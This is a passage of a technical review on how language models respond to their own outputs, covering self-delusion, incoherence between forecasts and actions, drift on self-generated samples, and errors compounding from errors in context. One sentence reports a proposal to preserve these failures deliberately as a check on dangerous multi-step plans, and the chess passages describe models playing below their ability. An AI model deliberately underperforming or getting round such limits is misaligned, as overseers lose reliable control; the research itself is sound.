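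The requirement that the first policy try every action also matters a lot. If none of the recorded players ever opened with a diamond, retraining would never introduce that opening. Brun and Sun therefore prove convergence only to the best policy among actions the first policy already takes. A language model technically meets the requirement because it gives every token some probability, but a long strategy can be so improbable that it never appears in a sample of realistic size.

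### Testing retraining on a padlock and on tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested the remedy on small transformers in two games, one for each failure. The game for self-delusion used a padlock with 15 two-way switches. A player flips one switch per turn, and the lock opens when all 15 match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the last five were random. The players in the training data knew the whole code and always opened the lock within 15 flips. The model could learn the ten fixed digits but had to guess the other five, and based on the training games it had every reason to expect its guesses to open the lock.

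The researchers then trained the model on its own games, marking the ones where it hadn't found the code as failures. This mostly fixed the false expectation, as their measure of delusion, the KL divergence between the model's forecast of the lock opening and the correct forecast, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model became only slightly better at finding the code, with its success rate rising from 16.3% to 17.1%. (A model trained only on random moves opened 0.05% of locks.) Retraining needed only the lock's response, whereas counterfactual teaching needs an expert to say what the right move would have been.

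To study predictor-policy incoherence, the researchers trained a model of 2.7 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They conditioned it on winning and had it play an opponent who moved at random. They then trained it on 10,000 of these games and repeated the process. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. The table gives averages over four repetitions. The divergence columns compare the model's moves with and without conditioning on winning, in the same way as κ.

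| Model conditioned on winning | Score going first | Score going second | Divergence going first | Divergence going second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The model played better after retraining, even when it went second, which it never did in the games it trained on. It still played much worse than a perfect player, who would beat a random opponent almost every time when going first. The divergence fell and then rose again. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees coherence only in the limit, but it leaves the cause of the better scores unclear. The model may have misjudged its own later moves less, or it may just have improved through more practice in the positions it tends to reach.

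### How far this explains the benefits of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts is now a standard part of post-training, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that it produces better agents partly because it removes these two failures. This training is quite closely related to the card game. Russo shows that REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, amounts to applying the goal-conditioning operator in tiny steps, with new attempts after every step.

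Fresh attempts do seem to help. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared training on a fixed dataset with training on outputs that the model keeps regenerating, on mathematics and instruction following. Regenerating the outputs worked much better, and doing so occasionally worked about as well as doing so constantly. The theory of incoherence predicts an advantage like this, but rival theories do too.

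One rival explanation is that an agent trained on expert records drifts into situations the experts never faced. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) stresses that such an agent recovers badly from errors because it has never seen what follows a non-expert action. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tested several hypotheses in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* and found most support for another explanation, that checking an answer is often easier to learn than producing one. On this account, training first learns the easy check, then searches only among policies that do well on it. Reasoning models' resistance to their own past errors could fit any of these accounts.

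Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues also point out that a model cannot create new information by sampling from itself. The card game requires no new information, because the random players' records already show that three diamonds always win. Retraining only makes the model use this fact when it picks its first card. In the padlock example, the expert records contain no failed guesses, so the model has to get them from the lock. The card game therefore suggests that search or reasoning could cure incoherence without retraining. The toy model has to pick its card without deliberating, but a model that can plan ahead could work out that it will follow one diamond with two more.

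Fixing the incoherence doesn't strictly require the model's own games either. The data only has to come from players who choose later actions the way the model will, so records of other players who always follow a diamond with two more would correct the forecast just as well.

Douglas and colleagues also suggest that developers might deliberately preserve both failures, to keep a powerful model from carrying out dangerous plans that take many steps. Ordinary post-training would make this hard, because on their account it removes the failures.

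### Looking for over-caution in current models

An incoherent agent can be expected to avoid plans that need several good moves in a row. Models' reports about themselves don't seem to show the same mistake, which would make them underestimate their chances of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chances on Python tasks before attempting them, and every model was overconfident. They then offered each model a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that it could complete about half. The models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates stayed too high even after failures in the same context. On longer coding tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

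*Blind Spots* (2026) also found overconfidence before the first action in newer open models, on tasks in a computer terminal. On one benchmark, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. These models show no sign of underconfidence, but none of this refutes the theory, because post-training may already have removed the incoherence, and a stated forecast can differ from the one implicit in a model's choice of action.

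Language models often overestimate how long they will take over a task. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that GPT-5's typical estimate was six times too long and GPT-4o's nearly four times, as if they were forecasting for a person. Two small open models tended to guess too low. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested more recent agents on 222 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated their own running time in 63%, 66% and 83% of forecasts, respectively. But in a preliminary study, Sol and the earlier Fable 5 gave estimates for a skilled human that were three to four times longer than those for themselves, so these two models weren't simply forecasting for the people in their training data.

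## What happens when a learner updates on its own samples

In the padlock and card game examples, something outside the model determined whether the lock opened or the game was won. Without such outside results, the learner has only its own guesses to learn from. In the simplest version, a learner starts with no information about a coin's bias. It simulates flips by sampling from its own forecast and updates on each result as if it came from a real coin.

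Let the learner start with a uniform prior, so that every probability of heads between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *n* flips with *h* heads, Bayes' rule gives heads on the next flip a probability of

$$q = \frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

The forecast starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after one head and reaches 3/4 after two.

### Random lock-in

On average, reading its own flips doesn't change the learner's forecast. It draws heads with probability *q*, which adds one to *h*, so the expected value of the next forecast is

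$$q \cdot \frac{h+2}{n+3} + (1-q)\cdot\frac{h+1}{n+3} = \frac{h+1+q}{n+3} = \frac{q(n+2)+q}{n+3} = q$$

A single run behaves very differently from the average. Later flips move the forecast less and less, and it eventually settles on a value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. That value depends heavily on the early flips. A run that opens with heads settles above 1/2 three times out of four.

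Probability theorists call this process Pólya's urn. An urn starts with one black and one red ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025), an undergraduate text, proves that the number of black balls follows the same random process as the number of heads from a coin with a uniformly random bias.

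The chance that the learner draws ten heads in a row is

$$\frac12 \times \frac23 \times \frac34 \times \cdots \times \frac{10}{11} = \frac{1}{11}$$

and the same is true of ten tails. Ten identical draws therefore have a probability of 2/11, or about 18%, compared with 2/1024, or about 0.2%, for a fair coin. Anyone watching the learner produce ten heads and then forecast an eleventh with probability 11/12 might suspect a bug. But if a mint made coins with uniformly spread biases and someone flipped each of them ten times, 2/11 of those records would also be all heads or all tails. Lock-in alone therefore doesn't show faulty inference.

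How much a learner's own samples change its later forecasts depends on its prior. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) compares a fair coin with a coin that always lands on the same side, though which side is unknown. A learner that is certain its coin is fair will keep forecasting 1/2 whatever it draws, while a learner with the second coin will repeat its first draw forever. Both learners start with a forecast of 1/2, so it takes a few self-generated flips to tell them apart.

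Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, used this fact to identify a trained network's implicit assumptions. They trained a small transformer on flips from coins with uniformly distributed biases, then had it generate 1,000 sequences of 450 flips each. The share of heads varied across sequences almost exactly as the uniform prior implies. When the sequences began with 32 given flips, five of them heads, the shares clustered around 0.18, with the spread that Bayes' rule predicts. The network's lock-in was therefore correct for its training data. Nobody yet knows whether the method works on large language models.

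### False belief about a real coin

If the learner bets on a real coin from the same mint, its imaginary flips provide no evidence about that coin, so counting them is the same mistake as in the prize-or-frog problem. The do-operator would remove all of them from the update.

If the learner forecasts 1/2, the average squared distance between its forecast and the coin's true bias is 1/12. After a long run of imaginary flips, its forecast has settled on a random number unrelated to the coin, and the average squared distance has doubled to 1/6. The learner's own estimate of this error, however, is now close to zero.

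Real evidence corrects this slowly. Suppose the learner updates on 100 flips it generated, with 90 heads, and then on 100 real flips, with 50 heads. Its forecast probability of heads is then 141/202, or about 0.70, when it should be 0.50.

Like the bet on the bag of poker chips, this false belief passes both parts of the test for self-reference. Over many runs, the forecast is too high as often as it is too low.

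### Systematic drift and the martingale property

Other learners do have a preferred direction. If a learner's forecast tends to rise whenever it reads its own flips, averaging over many runs will not make the error disappear. The martingale property rules out this kind of drift. (In probability theory, a martingale is a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game.) Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, define it for a sequence of observations *x* as

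$$P(x_{n+1} = z \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = P(x_{n+k} = z \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \quad \text{for every } k \geq 1$$

The left side is the model's forecast for the next observation. To estimate the right side, we sample *k* − 1 observations from the model, record its forecast for the *k*th, and average that forecast over many such continuations.

Bayesian learners must have this property when the data are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of a sequence is equally probable. Flips of one coin are exchangeable because their order gives no information about the bias. The property follows because swapping flip *n* + 1 with flip *n* + *k* leaves the probability of the whole sequence unchanged, so both flips must have the same chance of heads given the first *n*.

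Falck and colleagues give the example of a company testing a headache drug on 100 patients. Halfway through the trial, the company has a language model simulate the remaining 50 patients many times to decide whether to stop early. The patients' order is arbitrary, but if the model violates the martingale property, its prediction for a patient can depend on whether it simulates that patient first or last. The researchers call this an introspective hallucination because the model has changed its prediction just by querying itself.

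The property doesn't apply to most text, because order matters there. After "Once upon a", a model should forecast the next word very differently from the tenth word after it. Every model automatically meets a weaker requirement when it samples from its own probabilities. Its forecast for a fixed position, such as the hundredth token, can't change on average as it fills in the earlier tokens, by the law of total probability. A violation of the stronger property therefore means that the model treats position as informative when it shouldn't, not that its probabilities contradict each other.

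Passing the test also doesn't make a learner's beliefs true. The learner with the imaginary coin satisfies the martingale property perfectly and still ends up confidently wrong about the real one.

### Tests on the models of 2024

Falck and colleagues tested the open seven-billion-parameter models Llama 2 and Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in a few cases, GPT-4. They told each model that the data were independent draws from one source and gave it some examples, usually 20 to 100. The model then generated more.

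The first check compared the average of the first half of the generated data with the average of the second half. The second tested whether one draw predicted how later draws would change, which it shouldn't under the martingale property. To allow for chance, the researchers ran the same checks on an exact Bayesian learner and counted a model as failing if its result fell outside the learner's 95% range.

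| Data | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | Heads with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | Mostly passed when the model generated half as many flips as it had seen; failed more often at twice as many |
| Numbers | A bell curve with variance 1 and mean −1, 0 or 1 | Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed at mean −1; many passed at mean 0 over short stretches |
| Patient records | Disease in 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of those without | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed |

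GPT-4 was the main exception among the short runs of coin flips, failing for two of the three coins. GPT-3.5's pass on the numbers is less impressive than it looks, because its draws had a variance of 0.71. A Bayesian who knew the true variance of the source could not have produced a variance below 1.

The drift was clearest when the open models saw 100 flips and generated 1,000 more. They leaned increasingly towards heads as they went on. The researchers had expected some trouble over long stretches, because even a small chance of going off track at each step adds up, so they removed outlying runs.

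For a proper test, the models also had to be unable to tell their own draws from the data. GPT-4's chat format labels who wrote what, so the researchers pasted each of its draws back into the user's part of the prompt. The models would therefore have made the same forecasts if someone else had written the same flips, and a perfect learner of exchangeable data would have passed. By the two-part test, this drift is an ordinary failure of inference that becomes visible when the model generates its own data.

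The drift need not conflict with the roughly Bayesian updating that Gupta and colleagues found, because their flips came from outside the model. A small error in each update can be hard to see in that setting but build up over hundreds of flips when the model's output determines what it reads next.

All these models are now old, so the results don't show how current ones behave. It may still matter that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models in the study post-trained to follow instructions, generally did worst, though the study compared too few models to establish post-training as the cause. Falck and colleagues also trained the smaller GPT-3 on similar data, which helped but didn't make it pass every check.

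### Newer tests

Networks trained to be Bayesian predictors also have trouble satisfying the property. Reviewing earlier tests in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026) note that TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, violates it. Their own small transformer, trained only on coin flips, passed a weaker test that allows small drifts if they cancel out over time. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing for networks of this kind, reports that these networks' predictions became slightly too narrow over the first few self-generated samples and then stopped changing on average.

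*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in language models. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with each model reading its previous answers. Since there were only a few possible answers, they could read the exact probabilities instead of estimating them from samples. In their main example, the average forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised.

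They interpret the stable forecast as the model's real belief, which it needs some time to reach. Their accuracy figures for Llama make this hard to accept without qualification:

| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking once | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% |
| Repeated answers | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Repeated answers after five independent ones | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% |

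On all three tests, the belief that Llama settled into by itself was much less accurate than its first answer to a plain question. Some of the loss may come from the prompt, which asked for a list of answers and showed a made-up example of one. In the last row, the researchers first put into the context five answers that the model had given without seeing the others. This reduced the drift and restored the accuracy, so the presence of the model's own answers can't be the whole problem. Kim and colleagues also reduced the drift by training the model to make its early forecasts match its later ones, but they stress that a stable forecast can still be badly calibrated or false.

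A model can also drift while it reasons about a single question. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, about future events, contested opinions and the fate of academic papers. Another model rated how strongly each reasoning step supported a claim. The researchers then fitted a line to the changes in belief:

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}}$$

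For a Bayesian, the slope β₁ is zero, because a belief that will predictably rise should already be higher. This holds whether or not the data are exchangeable, since the belief is about one fixed claim.

With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged about 0.04 for future events and 0.10 for contested opinions. A slope of 0.10 means that a model that starts 20 percentage points more confident than another will gain 2 more points than the other at every step. For future events, forecasts tended to be less accurate when the slope was steeper. When two copies of a model debated these events instead, no slope differed significantly from zero, although those estimates were noisier.

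Random errors in the ratings can't easily explain the result, because a belief rated too high at first would seem to fall afterwards, pushing the slope below zero. A more plausible alternative is that models start with cautious wording and only later state a view they held all along. The ratings would then show a growing belief even if the model's own outputs hadn't strengthened it.

### What sampling temperature adds

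The imaginary coin has no drift because the learner draws from exactly the forecast it holds. Language models often run with a temperature setting *T* that changes the probabilities before each draw:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. At *T* = 0.5, the formula squares each probability and rescales, so a forecast of (0.6, 0.4) gives samples in the proportions (0.69, 0.31).

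Suppose a learner reads enough of these draws that its forecast becomes (0.69, 0.31). The program sharpens this forecast too, and reading the new draws moves the learner's forecast to (0.84, 0.16) and, after another round, to (0.96, 0.04). Each round squares the odds, which go from 1.5 to 2.25, 5.06 and then 25.6. At any temperature *T*, each round multiplies the logarithm of the odds by 1/*T*.

A forecast reproduces itself only if sharpening leaves it unchanged. For any *T* other than 1, this requires every token with a nonzero probability to have the same probability. An even split between two tokens therefore reproduces itself, but it is unstable below *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5, a forecast of 0.51 becomes 0.99 in seven rounds. At the same temperature, one round reduces a small probability ε on the second token to about ε², so a nearly certain forecast returns to certainty after a small disturbance.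 Below *T* = 1, only deterministic predictions, which put all the probability on one token, are stable. At *T* = 1, every forecast reproduces itself, and above 1, forecasts drift towards an even split.

This is an idealisation, because a real learner wouldn't replace its whole forecast every round. It would add the new draws to what it had already read. The urn can represent this too. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, reviews urns in which the chance of adding a black ball can be any function π of the current share *s* of black balls. The share tends to rise where π(*s*) is greater than *s* and to fall where it is smaller. Sharpening at *T* = 0.5 gives

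$$\pi(s) = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + (1-s)^2}$$

which is above *s* for every share between 1/2 and 1, and below it between 0 and 1/2. An urn that could have settled anywhere now ends up almost entirely one colour.

But it takes much longer to get there. Solving Franchini's growth equation for this case shows that (2*s* − 1)/(*s*(1 − *s*)) grows in proportion to the number of balls. A learner that has read 60 heads in 100 flips would typically need about 1,100 flips in total to reach 90% heads and 2,900 to reach 96%. The first calculation reached 96% in three rounds, but each of those rounds stood for an unlimited number of draws.

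A check that only compares averages, like the first one by Falck and colleagues, would miss this drift. If many runs start from an even split, half go to heads and half to tails, so their average forecast stays at 1/2. The slope used by He and colleagues would reveal the drift, because forecasts above 1/2 tend to rise and those below tend to fall.

Both calculations also assume that the learner doesn't correct for the sharpening of its draws. A learner that knew the temperature could do so by inferring an underlying 60% from 69% heads. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models make any such correction and how much sharpening contributes to their repetition loops.

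There is better evidence for a related effect in training, where a model's samples change its weights. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) finds that, in theory, training a model on exact samples from its own distribution has no systematic effect, just as with the imaginary coin. In the experiments, the model's output became steadily less varied under a standard recipe that dropped the least likely tokens when sampling and trained on each batch of samples twice. Exact sampling slowed this narrowing, and using each sample only once slowed it more. Doing both kept the output's variety constant, though the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions still shifted.

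## Errors that lead to more errors in a running sum

Each answer in a running sum is right or wrong, unlike the learner's imaginary coin flips, so the task can show whether a model gets worse after reading its own outputs. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a running sum in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to show that language models make more mistakes when the answers already in their context contain mistakes. They called this effect self-conditioning.

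In their task, the model first reads a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. The user then sends one word per turn, and the model replies with the new total, without showing its work. If "alone" is worth 46 and "doubt" is worth −64, a model that receives "alone" and then "doubt" should answer 46 and then −18. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. In separate tests, the models looked up values and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly.

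The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for the chance of a mistake to pass 50%.

A wrong total normally carries over into every later one, so Sinha and colleagues scored each turn on whether the model added the right value to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on this measure also fell as the turns went on.

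### Histories with a chosen error rate

Accuracy might fall simply because the context gets longer. To separate this from the effect of past mistakes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history is entirely correct, any decline since the first turn must come from length, and any further decline as the share of errors rises must come from the errors.

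The Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the history was correct, and their accuracy fell further as the researchers added errors to the history.

Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but they were still affected by earlier errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Errors in the history made all three less accurate, and this effect, called self-conditioning, seemed to grow with model size.

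Under this scoring, a model that noticed an old mistake and restored the true total would be marked wrong for that turn. This probably explains little of the effect, because none of the models could reliably add more than six values in one turn without writing out the steps, so they could hardly have re-added a hundred.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, also found a decline in accuracy that past errors don't seem to explain. Qwen3-8B processed 400 records in a row, writing a line for each and reading back its own lines. It had to number the records, add two integers and flag any code it had seen before. Errors in flagging codes rose from about 0.2% of steps in the first half to 1.1% in the second. They still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the context, although this left just five late errors on each of two machines.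 Some of the rise came from later steps being harder, since codes from 150 or 300 steps back could only reappear late in a run.

A single error can also persist without leading to new ones. Serval added 10 to the record number in one of the model's own lines. In all 20 runs, the model's number was still 10 too high about 20 steps later. Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring rule, the model had made no further mistakes, because it kept correctly adding one. When a reminder of the true number came before every later message, all 20 runs were correct again within two steps.

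### What reduces self-conditioning

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get answers right instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. The program also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. The reasoning the researchers read didn't refer to earlier answers.

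Gemma3 models that wrote out their working step by step, as asked, still got worse when the history contained errors. This time the errors were in artificial working as well as in the answers. When the history showed answers without any working, the models soon stopped writing out their own, even though they had been told to show it. They evidently imitated both the form and the accuracy of their earlier turns.

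In another test, a sliding window kept only the most recent turns in the context, and Gemma3 12B lasted longer as the window got smaller. This doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing errors, because a smaller window also shortens the context. The method suits a running sum unusually well, since the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

Telling models to check their previous total before adding to it helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used up their context, and accuracy then collapsed sooner than without them. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

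### Three explanations

There are at least three ways to explain why errors in the context cause more errors, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Contexts that should do harm | New errors | Would a perfect learner do this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure bias: the context is unlike the training data | Any unfamiliar context, even a correct one | Need not resemble the old ones | No |
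| Inference about the author's competence | Contexts that suggest a careless author | About as frequent as that author's | Yes |
| Copying | Contexts that contain a wrong answer or method to copy | Resemble the old ones | Only if the training texts repeat themselves in the same way |

### Exposure bias

Developers train language models by teacher forcing, so models are rarely trained on what follows their own mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) traces the term "exposure bias", which describes this mismatch between training and generation, to Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues. They suggested that errors could accumulate as the generated text becomes less like the training data.

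The idea resembles an older one in imitation learning, where a system that imitates an expert can drift into situations the expert never faced. For example, a car that learned only from good drivers might near the edge of the road. Suppose an imitator has a 1% chance of an error at each of 100 steps. If errors don't affect one another, it makes one error on average. If the first error makes every later step wrong, the average is about 37. In Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell's analysis of imitation learning, the expected number of errors grows in proportion to the length of the run in the best case and to its square in the worst.

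Exposure bias predicts that an unfamiliar context will cause errors even if everything in it is true. Serval's results fit this. Without added text, Qwen3-8B never misnumbered a record in 8,000 steps. When irrelevant text came before every message, it misnumbered records in all 20 runs, and a correct list of the codes seen so far was just as disruptive. But extra text can also distract a model for reasons unrelated to its training.

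The explanation also predicts that training on contexts with errors will help. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) trained three small models by reinforcement learning with wrong answers planted in the context. In tests that also had planted errors, these models were 43% more accurate than models with ordinary training when the errors were in the assistant's earlier turns, and 60% more accurate when they came from the user. But the same training could teach a model to stop copying, so these gains don't show whether the cause is exposure bias or copying.

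Self-conditioning didn't shrink as the models grew. This is harder to explain by exposure bias, since one would expect larger models to cope better with unfamiliar contexts.

### Inferring a careless author

Errors in a text are also evidence about who wrote it. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 that the author is careful and makes errors in 1% of steps, and 0.1 that the author is careless and makes them in 30%. Before reading any answers, it predicts an error with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039. After one error, Bayes' rule gives

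$$P(\text{careless} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.30}{0.1 \times 0.30 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.77$$

and the probability of an error at the next step is 0.77 × 0.30 + 0.23 × 0.01, or about 23%. A second error in a row raises it to almost 30%. It then takes about ten correct answers to cancel the effect of one error.

If the model's job is to continue the transcript plausibly, the increase from 3.9% to 23% is right, just as it is right to raise the probability of the mostly red bag after drawing a red chip. The increase may even be a reasonable forecast of the model's own work, because its past errors are evidence about its reliability. Treating those errors as interventions would discard that evidence. In the prize-or-frog problem, by contrast, the model's choice was not evidence about the hidden fact.

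The problem arises when a language model acts out its prediction that it will make an error. An accountant who expected errors in the afternoon's figures would check them more carefully. A model whose forecast gives a 23% chance of a wrong total, and which samples from that forecast, will write a wrong total 23% of the time, even if it could have worked out the right one.

The clearest evidence that models can behave like this comes from chess. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models on the text of 16 million human games. The larger one scored 70% against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win, but only 17% when each game began with 20 random moves.

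Karvonen suspected that the model treated the random moves as a sign of weak players and played weakly itself. A simple classifier that estimated the players' skill from the model's internal activity rated 99.4% of such games as low-skill. Karvonen then computed the average difference in activity between games by strong and weak players, and added it to the model's activity during play. This raised the model's score from 17% to 43% after random openings, but only from 70% to 72% in ordinary games. The model had therefore been playing below its ability after random openings. The rest of the drop in score may come from unfamiliar positions, as expected from exposure bias.

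In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that predicts the moves of human players with a given rating. They selected more than a million positions where it predicted a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. Classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the model's internal activity with about 96% accuracy, whatever the rating. Retraining only the last layer, which turns this activity into moves, raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14% to 83%. So the model still had most of the information it needed for the better move. But Maia-2 receives the rating as an input, so the experiment shows how a model can imitate a weak player when given a low rating, not that it would infer weakness from past errors.

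Inference about the author could also explain why size doesn't help with the running sum. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at finding the most likely continuation of a text, and that a transcript full of errors is most likely to continue with more errors.

However, it can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a model generates its own transcripts from the mixture of careful and careless authors. Errors would cluster in about a tenth of its runs, but by the martingale property the average error rate would be 3.9% at both turn 1 and turn 100. In the experiments, average accuracy fell over time even when the models wrote their own histories, so something else, perhaps length, must have contributed.

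Sinha and colleagues found the same decline over the turns at temperature zero, where the program always picks the most likely token. This is also hard to explain as acting out, because even the careless author is right 70% of the time, so the right total would remain the most likely answer and the model would make no errors. In chess, acting out can still produce blunders at this setting because weak players tend to fall for the same tempting moves, so a blunder can be the most likely move. Wrong totals probably vary more. A history in which nearly every total is wrong might still mislead a model at temperature zero by suggesting that the answers follow some rule other than addition.

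### Copying the earlier error

If models copy errors from their context, their new errors should resemble the old ones. *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023) reported an early sign of this. The model was 7 to 200 times as likely to produce a certain type of error if the code in its context already contained one. Most of its errors still occurred in contexts without such errors. The correlation could also arise because the model infers what kind of programmer wrote the code, since programmers have habitual mistakes.

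Multiple-choice questions allow a closer test. Nam and colleagues gave seven small open models hard science questions and planted a randomly chosen wrong option as the assistant's answer in earlier turns. If the models' wrong answers had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, a third of them would have matched the planted one. After two such turns, 45 to 87% matched, depending on the model, and after ten turns, 75 to 99% did. This is strong evidence of copying, though a perfect learner might do some of it too. An author who has answered the same question ten times in the same way will probably do so again. (Reasoning models that repeat themselves word for word are a more extreme case, with causes of their own.)

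A model can copy the structure of an earlier attempt as well as its answer. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models wrong solutions to problems and told them to check each one before writing a new solution. One task was the Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each attempt has a tree-like structure, so the researchers could count how many changes would turn one attempt into another. The models' new attempts were closer to the wrong draft than attempts they made without seeing it, even when the researchers stated in the prompt that the draft was wrong and warned against copying it.

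These results also limit the claim that thinking removes self-conditioning. The table shows accuracy on 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Cheng and colleagues chose these problems because leading open models solved them inconsistently.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
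| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 41.4% |

The strongest models lost little accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B lost more than half of its accuracy. The running sum may have been easier for reasoning models because they could ignore their old answers. In this experiment, the prompt told them to examine the wrong drafts.

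The drafts came from a few of the open models, so most models saw another model's mistakes rather than their own. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own solutions, and its accuracy gradually fell. When it instead made independent attempts and the most common answer was used, accuracy rose with the number of attempts.

### Authorship and the assistant's place in the transcript

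The term self-conditioning suggests that a model responds specially to its own errors, but Sinha and colleagues wrote the errors into the model's history themselves. The model hadn't made them, so they weren't fair evidence of its reliability. The experiment shows that errors in the assistant's turns lead to more errors, but not whether it matters who actually made them.

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 defended wrong answers with claims they could often reject when asked about them separately, an effect known as hallucination snowballing. The test used yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The questions were too hard to answer in a single step, but both models gave a yes or no as their first word more than 95% of the time. GPT-4, for example, said that 9,677 was not prime and then claimed that it equals 13 × 745, which is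 9,685. The models gave far fewer wrong answers when asked to reason first, which current models usually do without being asked. The experiment didn't test whether the models would have defended the same wrong answers if someone else had given them.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, came closer to such a test by placing identical errors in either the model's turn or the user's. The study measured what Tsui calls the blind spot:

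$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

A blind spot of 0 means the error's location makes no difference, and a blind spot of 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 0.645. Some errors were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, so lack of knowledge can't explain the blind spot.

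Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data in which assistants almost never correct themselves. In several popular datasets of example answers, the typical answer contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. Training one small model on 5,306 reasoning traces, many of which included corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%. Across the tested models, adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with.

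These errors were also planted, so the blind spot depends on whether an error appears in the assistant's turn, not on whether the model wrote it. Even the effect of position is slightly uncertain, because the model had to continue an unfinished turn in one condition and started a new one in the other. Tsui therefore makes claims only about conversational role.

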